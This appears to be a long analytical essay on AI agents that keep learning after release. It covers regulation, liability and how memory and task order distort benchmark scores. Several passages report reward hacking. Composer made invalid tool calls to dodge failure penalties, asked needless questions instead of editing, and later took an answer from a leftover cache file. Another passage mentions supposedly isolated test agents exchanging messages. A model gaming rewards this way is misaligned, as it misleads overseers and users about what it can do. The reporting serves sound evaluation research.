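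Counting successes throughout learning gives a higher score to a system that learns quickly. A test at the end doesn't measure how many attempts the learner needed, so it favours a system that memorises patterns from a huge amount of data.

Mikolov and colleagues kept two other boundaries. In a public competition they proposed, developers would practise in the full simulated world for a limited time, and the organisers would then set tasks considerably different from those in it, perhaps with a teacher who speaks a new language. The new tasks protect independence, even though the learner keeps changing while it works on them. The machine would also start in a controlled "kindergarten" and connect to the real world only later. Developers can therefore give up the test phase and still use new test tasks and decide when to release the machine. They do lose identity, because the learner will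 have changed by the time anyone reads its score.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's training of Composer on live use is the best-documented test of whether the separation can be maintained in a commercial product, though everything known about it comes from the company. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. In a five-hour cycle, Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, and releases the new checkpoint only if it passes the company's test suites, which include its own benchmark, CursorBench.

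Speed matters because training works best on data produced by the model being trained, which is almost always what a five-hour cycle provides. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Using data from real users also avoids the error introduced by simulating them, which is much harder than simulating a programmer's computer.

Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the length of the test, any margin of error or whether the percentages are relative. If they are, an edit survival rate of 80% would have risen to 81.8%. A randomised comparison is still better evidence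 than a rising training score, because people can notice when a high-scoring edit is useless.

Composer also learned to game its reward twice. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer began to make invalid calls, which avoided the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

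The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers often want such questions, but the reward never favored editing over asking, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

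Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. That is plausible where users notice the problem. A user who gets a broken tool call knows that something went wrong, but a user who gets an unnecessary question may simply answer it. A check before release can find only the faults that someone has designed it to find. Cursor credits monitoring with catching the unnecessary questions, which suggests that the test suites hadn't flagged them.

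### A shorter separation

Cursor's cycle still separates training, evaluation and deployment. The checkpoint that answers users doesn't change while it is in service, and a new one replaces it only after it has been tested. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied agents, recommends a similar arrangement. Robots log their successes, failures and human takeovers, developers use these records to update the system offline, and each numbered version must pass validation before it reaches the robots.

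A five-hour cycle leaves too little time for some tests. Automated coding tasks fit into it, but three weeks of red-teaming do not, and nobody can observe a month of use of a checkpoint that is in service for an afternoon. For properties that Cursor can measure quickly, the model it tests is still the model it deploys. For properties that take longer to measure, the last thorough test was run on an earlier checkpoint.

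Small losses can also add up. Suppose a suite has 1,000 tasks and the model passes about 60% of them. Chance typically moves the score by about 1.5 percentage points, so nobody would notice a decline of 0.1 points between checkpoints. At one release every five hours, a 30-day month has 144 releases, and a decline of that size at each one could total more than 14 points. Someone who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one might approve all 144. Also comparing each one with a fixed older checkpoint would reveal the decline.

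Independence weakens too, even if Cursor keeps every test task out of the training data. Using the same suite many times a week to choose which checkpoints to release favours those that happen to do well on it. Traceability depends on records. Cursor could save and number each checkpoint, and each release is a separate decision. But users see the name "Composer", not the checkpoint behind it, and no one can easily trace a model's habit to particular interactions among billions of tokens.

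It's unclear whether the loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the release post from May 2026, describes the model's training at length but doesn't mention learning from live use. It does report further reward hacking, this time on artificial tasks. In one, Composer had to rebuild a function deleted from a codebase, and it recovered the function's signature from a leftover cache file. In August, Cursor's product page for the model still described the loop in the present tense, with an improved checkpoint "multiple times a day", but this one-sentence summary is weak evidence that the practice continued.

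No frontier developer appears to have confirmed that it continuously updates a general-purpose model's weights from live use. In February 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, inferred that xAI was using continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. That is a guess, since weekly releases can also be trained conventionally. Cursor may be worth watching, because in June the company behind it was training a model from scratch that it described as similar in size to the leading ones. SpaceX has since acquired the company, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. The announcement didn't mention whether the model would learn from live use.

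### When the EU requires a new assessment

A law that requires approval before release has to define when a changed system needs approval again. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this check itself.

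Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. Under the same article, if a system continues to learn, changes to it and its performance don't count as substantial as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

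Suppose a bank's agent assesses loan applications and learns from repayments. If the bank's supplier documented in advance that the agent would adjust its estimates every month, and specified how its performance could change, those adjustments need no new assessment. If the agent begins to rely on applicants' postcodes in a way nobody planned, and discriminates as a result, the change is a substantial modification. Cases between these two are harder to classify because the Act sets no numerical limit on how much a learning system may change, and writing only that "the system will improve with use" specifies almost nothing in advance. The Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification.

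Two other articles deal with learning after release. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. If the bank's agent rejects everyone from one district, it collects no data on who would have repaid, so its records keep supporting the rejections. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still complies.

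These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives their new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

The Act refers to systems that continue to learn, not to changes in weights, so an agent whose saved notes change how it judges applicants could fall under the same rules as one with new weights. This reading is closer to Pacchiardi and colleagues' view than to the essay's.

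### Plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. Congress established the legal basis for this procedure in December 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI.

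Under the guidance, a manufacturer should provide a description of the specific changes it intends to make, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it. The assessment compares the benefits of the changes with their risks and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

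Suppose a program flags possible cancers in photographs of skin. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras, provided that the new version still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms than before. The manufacturer would release only versions that pass. Extending the program to diagnose eczema would require a new submission.

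Under this procedure, the FDA approves a range of future systems and the method for choosing among them. A device in the clinic counts as the authorised one if it came from the authorised process and passed the authorised test, even if the agency never examined that version. A competitor that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent must still compare it with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one changed under the plan.

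Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Vokinger and others, who argued for monitoring continuously learning devices after approval and running standard tests on them as they learn.

### Whether these rules fit a general-purpose agent

Both sets of rules rely on an intended purpose, which a general-purpose agent hardly has. The skin program does one task, and two or three numbers describe how well. The billing agent writes scripts on Monday, drafts a contract on Tuesday and plans an office move on Wednesday. A plan could not list every acceptable change to this agent, and permitting "better performance on office work" would exclude almost nothing. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly argue that developers can run a full set of tests after each update to a system with well-defined tasks, but not after each update to an agent that does almost anything and learns separately for every user.

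A user can also change an agent's purpose without changing the agent, and a one-sentence instruction that does so could have more legal effect than a month of weight updates. Emailing bills isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. But if an employee asks the same agent which individual customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use may well be high-risk, and the firm can take on a provider's duties under the Act.

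The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025 and don't include a conformity assessment. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model that its provider trains further is still the same model. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

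Composer 2.5 may well be over that threshold. Cursor says that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training on top of the open model Kimi K2.5. If the total includes the training of Kimi K2.5, the additional training used more than five times as much compute as the original. But a single five-hour update would use only a tiny fraction of the total, and the episode with the clarifying questions shows that a series of such updates can change how an agent works. Compute is therefore a poor way to identify important changes in behaviour, though it is a reasonable way to identify large training runs.

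Part of the FDA's approach could still apply. Cursor's cycle already has a method for making changes, a test and a release decision. As far as the company has disclosed, it lacks an outside body that reviews the method, minimum scores set in advance, and a commitment about what happens when a checkpoint falls below them. A regulator or a large customer could ask for all three without knowing every way people will use the agent. The agreement would cover what must stay the same, such as asking permission before deleting data, and let everything else change. Goemans and colleagues likewise recommend adding rules for complete systems, for the companies that provide them and for agents' interactions, because pre-release model tests can't cover everything.

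### Who pays when a changed agent does harm

A customer who loses money because of an agent needs someone to hold responsible. With a frozen agent, the main candidates are the developer that released it and the firm that used it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay, harm from an agent that learns continually may come from its original training, from what it learned in use, or from both together, and the last is especially hard to attribute to anyone's decision.

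A partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, writing in a 2026 opinion column in Mint, proposes dividing liability between developers and the organisations that use their models. Developers would have to build safety guardrails that survive continual learning. After that, their liability would end "at the meter", as an electricity company's does, and the organisation using the model would be strictly liable for any harm, however careful it had been. The column's examples are a law firm whose model becomes very good at finding loopholes that criminals could exploit, and a hospital whose model learns which treatments could kill without detection.

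This division makes sense when the learning happens inside one organisation. The hospital chooses what its model learns from, can stop the learning, and has a strong reason to be careful if it must pay for mistakes. The division works badly when a developer pools what it learns from all its customers, as Cursor does, because one firm's programmers can slightly change the model that another firm uses the same evening. The second firm can't see the first firm's interactions or refuse the update, so strict liability would punish it for something it doesn't control. Under the proposal, someone must also decide whether the guardrails were durable enough, and a court could hardly do that without the checkpoint that caused the harm and a record of the training since release.

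The EU's new Product Liability Directive leaves more of the risk with the manufacturer. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after release if the cause was a software update under its control. Under the directive's preamble, when continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as placed on the market at the time of the change. Each such change therefore restarts the period for bringing claims, and a certificate issued before the change gives the manufacturer little protection.

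Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover a firm's lost revenue, so it would not help the billing firm that charged $19.99 for a debt of $1,999. That firm would have to rely mainly on its contract with the developer. The contract would need to specify who bears the cost of errors that the agent learned in use, and require the developer to record which checkpoint handled each request.

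## What a benchmark score means when the agent learns during the test

Before signing such a contract, the firm will probably ask for the agent's benchmark score, which the developer will give as a percentage. For a frozen agent, the percentage is an estimate of how often it will succeed at similar tasks. If the agent learns during the test, the percentage also depends on the order of the tasks, and it may not match the agent's success rate at any one moment.

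### What an ordinary score assumes

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the usual statistical reasoning, which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, hypothetical set of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set. If the questions are drawn independently and the model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

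This calculation assumes that the result on one task has no effect on the result on another. The tester can then give the tasks in any order, and the agent that attempts task 100 is the same as the one that attempted task 1. Testers usually discard the agent's experience after each task to ensure this.

When an agent keeps memory between tasks, its results on those tasks are no longer independent. If it saves a note during task 12 that helps with task 13, the second result depends on the first. If the tester swaps the two tasks, the note comes too late to help. By task 100 the agent may carry notes from 99 earlier tasks, so the score averages the results of a hundred slightly different versions of the agent. Tasks can also affect one another through channels that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly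 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026.

When benchmark questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, statisticians correct the standard error for the similarity within each group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* shows that this correction can make the standard error more than three times as large. But it doesn't account for an agent that changes between questions, whose score may depend on the order of the questions. A single run uses only one order, so it can't show how the agent would have scored in another.

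### One hundred tasks and one hidden rule

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 40 of them depend on one undocumented rule, for instance that a billing system stores amounts in cents. Only one of the 40 reveals the rule, through an error message. The agent solves 30 of the other 60 tasks, whatever the order. It fails every rule task up to and including the revealing one, then solves every rule task after it. If the revealing task is the *k*th of the 40, the agent's score is 30 + (40 − *k*).

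| Position of the revealing task among the 40 | Rule tasks solved | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39 | 69 |
| Twentieth | 20 | 50 |
| Last | 0 | 30 |
| Average over random orders | 19.5 | 49.5 |

An agent that keeps no memory between tasks scores 30 in every order, so memory adds between 0 and 39 points here, depending on how the tester happened to number the tasks.

The usual error bar doesn't show this. Its formula gives a 95% interval of 60 to 78 for the score of 69, and 21 to 39 for the score of 30. The intervals are far apart, although the agent and the tasks are the same. The revealing task is equally likely to fall in any of the 40 positions, and the interval contains the true average of 49.5 in only 20 of them, which is half the time instead of the intended 95%.

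Repeating the test in the same order would give the tester false confidence, because this agent would score 69 every time. To get a valid error bar, the tester has to repeatedly wipe the agent's memory, shuffle the tasks and run the whole sequence, then measure how much the final scores vary. In this example, their standard deviation is 11.5 points. Averaging over ten random orders reduces the standard error to just under 4 points, but requires 1,000 task attempts instead of 100.

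Even running the tasks in ten different orders addresses only the uncertainty that comes from order. The benchmark contains one hidden rule, which the agent happened to be able to learn. Another benchmark might hide a rule that the agent can't learn, and reshuffling the tasks in this one wouldn't reveal that.

The 49.5% average is also easy to misread, because the agent never has that success rate. Before the revealing task, it would score 30 on a fresh copy of the test. Afterwards it would score 70, because it would know the rule from the start. A firm that will use the agent for a year cares mostly about the 70, while a firm that will use it for one afternoon also needs to know how soon the agent is likely to meet the revealing task.

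### How much order matters in practice

Unlike the agent in the example, real agents also save bad notes, so memory can hurt them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, which retested two published memory systems on web-browsing tasks. One of them, ReasoningBank, saves general lessons from both successes and failures. On the WebArena benchmark in its standard order, an agent succeeded at 56.3% of tasks with ReasoningBank and 54.8% without memory. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent did 4.5 points worse with memory than without it.

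The standard order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory passed about 75% of the tasks at the start and under 40% after task 150. They suspect that the task writers began with simple ones. An easy start gives a learning agent early successes to take notes on, but real users won't arrange their requests this way.

The researchers also read the notes and found that the agent kept advising itself to use an API, a way for programs to request data directly, although it had only a web browser. Better information about the environment and the tasks recovered 31% of the loss, and the rest remains unexplained. Even the 1.5-point gain in the standard order may be noise, since a statistical test on three runs gave *p* = 0.23.

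Memory also made results less repeatable when the task order stayed the same. The variation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons and fell in five. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs measure any single gap only roughly, but the direction is fairly consistent. When an agent succeeds early by luck, it saves a useful note that helps it succeed again, so small random differences grow.

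*Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) separates the two sources of variation for an agent doing simulated household chores. Changing the task order produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and randomness in the model's output produced one of 1.1 points. If the two are independent, task order accounts for nearly three quarters of the combined variance, which a tester would miss by rerunning the agent in only one order.

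Task order can even affect which memory system scores best. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tested several ways of using memory to predict an agent's next steps, running each of six benchmarks in three different orders. Without memory, accuracy varied between orders by less than 1 point on five benchmarks and by 1.6 points on the sixth. With memory, the best system on some benchmarks depended on the order. In every case, though, at least one memory system did better than no memory.

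A random task order isn't always the right one to test. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.13 when similar tasks were grouped and 39.63 when the order was random. A firm's billing work comes in batches, with most invoices at the end of the month, so grouped tasks may predict the agent's performance there better than shuffled ones. Testers should choose orders that resemble the way work will arrive, try several, and report which kinds they used.

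Few researchers test agents with more than one task order, mainly because each new order means rerunning every task, every memory update and the checks along the way. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026), which proposes a more detailed way to evaluate agents' memories, lists as a limitation that most of its main experiments use one fixed order.

### Whether learning from the test is cheating

Machine-learning researchers have long had a rule against training on the test set, because a model that has memorised the answers may do badly on anything new. Whether an agent that learns during the test breaks this rule depends on what it learns from and whether it would have the same information in real use.

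| What the agent learns from | Example | When the score is still informative |
|---|---|---|
| The question, without its answer | It practises on problems like the one it has to solve | Users would give it the same time and computing power |
| The grader's feedback | It submits a program, sees that it failed and tries again | Users would have the same check, and the tester reports the number of attempts |
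| Answers to earlier tasks | After task 12 it sees the correct script, and it uses what it learned on task 13 | The old answer doesn't simply solve the new task |
| The answer itself | It finds the solution file on the test computer | Never, if the test is meant to measure problem-solving |

Practising on a test question before answering it is as legitimate as reading the question carefully, though it takes more computation. The resulting score is misleading if the tester compares it with that of a model that answered immediately. It is also misleading if the agent saw the whole test before answering any of it, because an agent writing a billing script for a user on Tuesday can't practise on Wednesday's requests.

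Feedback from the grader can reveal the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, an agent that may resubmit until the grader accepts its answer will be right within four tries, whatever it knows. But a programmer's agent can normally run the tests, read the errors and try again, so a benchmark that forbids retries tests it under conditions it rarely faces in use.

Employees often learn from the answers to earlier tasks. Testers can fairly let an agent do the same if they score each of its answers before showing it the correct one, a method called prequential scoring. This doesn't help when a task repeats, as happened in the test with simulated bank customers, because the agent has already been shown the answer.

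An agent that finds the answer instead of working it out has bypassed the problem, much as Composer 2.5 did with the leftover cache file. Finding the file may have taken skill, but the score was supposed to measure whether the agent could rebuild the deleted function.

### Training on questions without answers

The most thorough way to learn from a question is to train on it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define test-time training as setting up a separate learning problem for each test question. An ordinary model has to be ready for every question, but a model trained this way can specialise in the question it has been given and ignore the rest.

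An agent can learn during a test without one task affecting another. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that checks its confidence by comparing the probabilities of its two most likely actions. If they are close, it writes one practice example similar to the question, trains on it briefly, answers the question and then restores its original weights. Accuracy rose by 5.48 points on average over four tests of tool use. Every question starts from the same weights, so the order of the questions can't matter and the ordinary error bar still applies.

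The same holds for longer tasks if the agent discards the changes after each task. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated a small set of extra weights every few steps while an agent worked through household chores or software repairs. Success rates rose by up to 5.0 points, and the tasks took 1.9 times as long. The agents that improved could often already do the tasks but tended to lose their way in long ones. Updates were risky when an agent was stuck, because it then trained on its own repeated mistakes.

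Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, gives up this separation between questions. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on all the questions in a benchmark without showing it any answers. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 answers to each question.
2. A program takes the most common final answer as the presumed correct one.
3. The program rewards answers that match it and adjusts the model's weights, using 32 of the 64 answers.
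4. The model goes through the questions again with its new weights.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Voting can only bring out knowledge that the model already partly has.

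The method works even though the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the vote picked the correct answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts produce three answers of 12, one of 7 and six different wrong answers. The program takes 12 as correct, but it rightly withholds the reward from the six other wrong answers, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

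That explanation is incomplete. In this example, only the three 12s receive a reward, so the model becomes more likely to answer 12. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote with every round. The improvement therefore has to come from questions where the vote is right, and from methods the model learns on those questions and applies to others.

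Some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to finish its answers before it runs out of space, which has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500. Before training, it got 25.9% of the easiest problems right and 36.3% of the mid-level ones, which suggests that difficulty wasn't the main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, near the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2%.

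Training a model on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others, so the gains were not just memorised answers. The trained model's single attempts also did better than the original model's majority vote over 64 attempts, which is a fairer comparison than the jump from 12.9% to 40.2%.

The improvement took a lot of computation. The researchers used eight A100 graphics processors and went through the AIME questions 80 times. If each pass covered all 30 questions, the model wrote about 154,000 answers to raise its score by roughly eight questions. The 40.2% fairly measures what a small model can do after long practice on a known set of questions, but it shouldn't be listed alongside the score of a model that saw each question once.

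### Training on the grader's score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues go further and train the model on the grader's scores, one problem at a time. The scores are continuous, such as the speed of a program, so even a small improvement changes the score. Training costs about $500 per problem.

On Erdős's overlap problem, the trained model lowered the upper bound to 0.380876*n*, compared with 0.380906*n* for the same number of attempts by the frozen model. The difference was much larger in a competition to write a fast program for graphics processors. On one type of processor, the trained model's best program took 1,161 microseconds, the frozen model's best took 5,390, and the best human entry took 1,371.

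Much of that difference comes from letting the model build on its earlier solutions, which the frozen model in this comparison could not do. In a separate comparison on the same task, the researchers switched the two ingredients on and off:

| | Starts from scratch each time | Builds on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | 5,352 µs | 2,061 µs |
| Trained weights | 5,274 µs | 1,203 µs |

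Training alone achieved almost nothing, but training combined with earlier solutions cut the time by a further 42%. Although the table covers only one competition, it suggests that weight updates help mainly when the model also has good intermediate work to improve on.

The method did worse than AlphaEvolve on one of the mathematical inequalities, and in another programming contest its best programs were not significantly faster than the top human entries.

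Calling any of this cheating would make little sense, because the goal is the solution itself, and anyone can check a mathematical construction or time a program without knowing how the model found it. The danger is that the model improves the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers guard against this in their biology problem, where the model wrote a program to remove noise from measurements of gene activity. The model trained on data from the pancreas, and the researchers tested the program on two other datasets. It scored 0.71 and 0.73, against 0.64 for the best existing method. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the program, still cautioned that a better score on such a benchmark may not lead to new biological insights.

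The figures measure what $500 of computing can achieve on one problem, and they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on the next problem.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

Some benchmarks require the agent to learn. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent into unfamiliar turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to try actions, work out what they do and plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so it measures how much experience the agent needs as well as whether it succeeds.

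In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its weights did not change in either case. The harnesses differed in what the model could keep from one move to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning between requests, and OpenAI's software condenses the conversation when it grows long, a process called compaction. Suppose the model works out on its fifth move that a red switch opens a door, after ruling out two other explanations. With the Standard harness, it may write down the rule but lose its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. With the Provider Adapter, those reasons are still available on the sixth move.

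ARC Prize tested both harnesses with several settings for how long the model reasons. Four of the six are enough to show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
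| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different rows. The gap is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort barely affects the score, and the model with no extra reasoning scores 34 points higher than it does on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less. A likely reason is that a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before each move.

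OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early moves as well as its reasoning about them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize has since measured a similar effect itself.

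ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness score compares models from different companies when all have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. In both cases the agent learns only from the game it is playing, which is how the benchmark is meant to work, so neither involves cheating.

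The choice between them is partly about fairness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply in July that standard settings keep comparisons fair. OpenAI answers that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it disadvantages them. Both points are sound. Giving every model the same interface still favours those that happen to write good notes. The Provider Adapter compares models together with their memory systems, so a reader can't tell how much each part contributes.

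For a firm choosing a coding agent, the more useful score is the one from the harness most like the product it will use. For Codex, which keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, that is the Provider Adapter score. If the firm's engineers write their own scaffold and save only short notes between calls, the Standard score may be the better guide, and the results in the table are a good reason to change the scaffold.

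Mixing the two scores leads to errors. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the real improvement was about 55 points, not 92.

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 has several levels, and the agent carries what it learned on the first level into the second. The levels are not independent, so error bars should be calculated with each game as one task. The Standard harness keeps the agent's notes only for the current game. A score of 62.7% is strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game while playing it, but it doesn't show whether the model would play its twentieth game better than its first.

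## How to measure learning over a sequence of tasks

Testers need to score an agent at several points in its experience, because a single percentage can't show whether its twentieth game goes better than its first. They also have to rule out reasons other than learning why the later scores might be higher.

### A grid of scores

Suppose an agent practises billing, then contracts, then office moves. After each stage, the tester pauses the learning and tests the agent on fresh tasks of all three kinds. Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the agent's score on task set *j* after stage *i* of *T*, and let *b*(*j*) be an untrained agent's score on set *j*.

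| | Set 1: billing | Set 2: contracts | Set 3: office moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Not needed | 25 | 20 |
| After stage 1 (billing) | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After stage 2 (contracts) | 70 | 75 | 35 |
| After stage 3 (office moves) | 60 | 70 | 80 |

Researchers usually condense such a grid into three numbers:

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Final average | Mean of *R*(*T*, *j*) over all sets | (60 + 70 + 80) / 3 = 70 |
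| Backward transfer | Mean of *R*(*T*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*) for *j* < *T* | (−20 − 5) / 2 = −12.5 |
| Forward transfer | Mean of *R*(*j* − 1, *j*) − *b*(*j*) for *j* > 1 | (5 + 15) / 2 = +10 |

Backward transfer measures how learning later tasks changed the agent's performance on earlier ones, and a negative value means the agent forgot. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helped the agent with tasks it had not yet practised.

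The final average of 70 does not show whether the agent learned, because an agent that scored 70 on all three sets from the start and never changed would have the same average.

That unchanging agent would also have a backward transfer of 0, which looks better than −12.5. Backward transfer can be higher for an agent that learns less. If the agent had reached only 60 on billing after stage 1 and stayed there, billing would contribute 0 instead of −20, although the final billing score is 60 either way. The measure also compares scores at only two moments per set, so it misses a temporary drop like the stability gap that Meinert and colleagues describe.

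Some researchers therefore measure forgetting from the highest earlier score:

forgetting of set *j* = (highest *R*(*i*, *j*) for *i* < *T*) − *R*(*T*, *j*).

Forgetting is 20 for billing and 5 for contracts. The mean is 12.5, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. The two measures differ when a set's score improves after its own stage. If practising contracts had raised the billing score from 80 to 90 before it fell to 60, forgetting for billing would be 30, but backward transfer would still be −20.

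Forward transfer measures only how well an agent does on a set before practising it. The agent reached 80 on office moves after practice, but a fresh agent that practised only those might have reached 90. Earlier learning would then have lowered the agent's score by ten points, even though forward transfer would still be +10. Neural networks that have trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

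Publishing the whole grid avoids most of these problems, but it requires *T*² rounds of testing for *T* task sets, or 400 rounds for 20 sets. The tester also has to use copies of the agent, because an agent that saves notes would otherwise learn from the tests.

### Scoring each task before the agent learns from it

Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") scoring records the reward *r*(*t*) on each task *t* before the agent may learn from it, then averages these rewards. It suits a continuous stream of user requests better than methods that require labelled sets of tasks with pauses for testing.

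Cumulative regret compares the same rewards with those of some reference agent, whose reward on task *t* is *r**(*t*):

regret after *N* tasks = sum of *r**(*t*) − *r*(*t*) for *t* = 1 to *N*.

Suppose a steady agent solves 70% of its tasks from the first day, while a slow starter solves 40% of its first 60 tasks and 90% of all later ones. After 100 tasks, the steady agent has solved 70 and the slow starter 60, so their regrets, measured as the shortfall from a perfect agent, are 30 and 40. Yet if both agents were tested at that point, the slow starter would score 90% and the steady agent 70%. The slow starter's total catches up after 150 tasks and leads by 150 to 140 after 200. A firm should therefore prefer the steady agent for a three-week project and the slow starter if it will use the agent for years.

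Prequential scores also don't measure forgetting unless old kinds of work come back. The agent in the grid lost 20 points on billing, but its prequential scores would not reflect that loss if all its later requests concerned contracts and office moves. If the tester scored each new set as a block before practice began, the prequential results for contracts and office moves would be 30 and 35, although the final average is 70.

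Regret also depends on the choice of reference agent. Regret against a perfect agent grows even when the tasks are impossible, so a high value may reflect the tasks more than the agent. Regret against the same agent without its experience isolates the effect of that experience, and a negative value means the agent learned something useful.

### A better learner or a stronger model

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, use that last comparison with the sign reversed. They run a system once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every task, and call the difference in reward its gain. They then divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

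normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without).

A system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25%. A stronger model starts from a higher baseline, so its strength alone doesn't count as learning.

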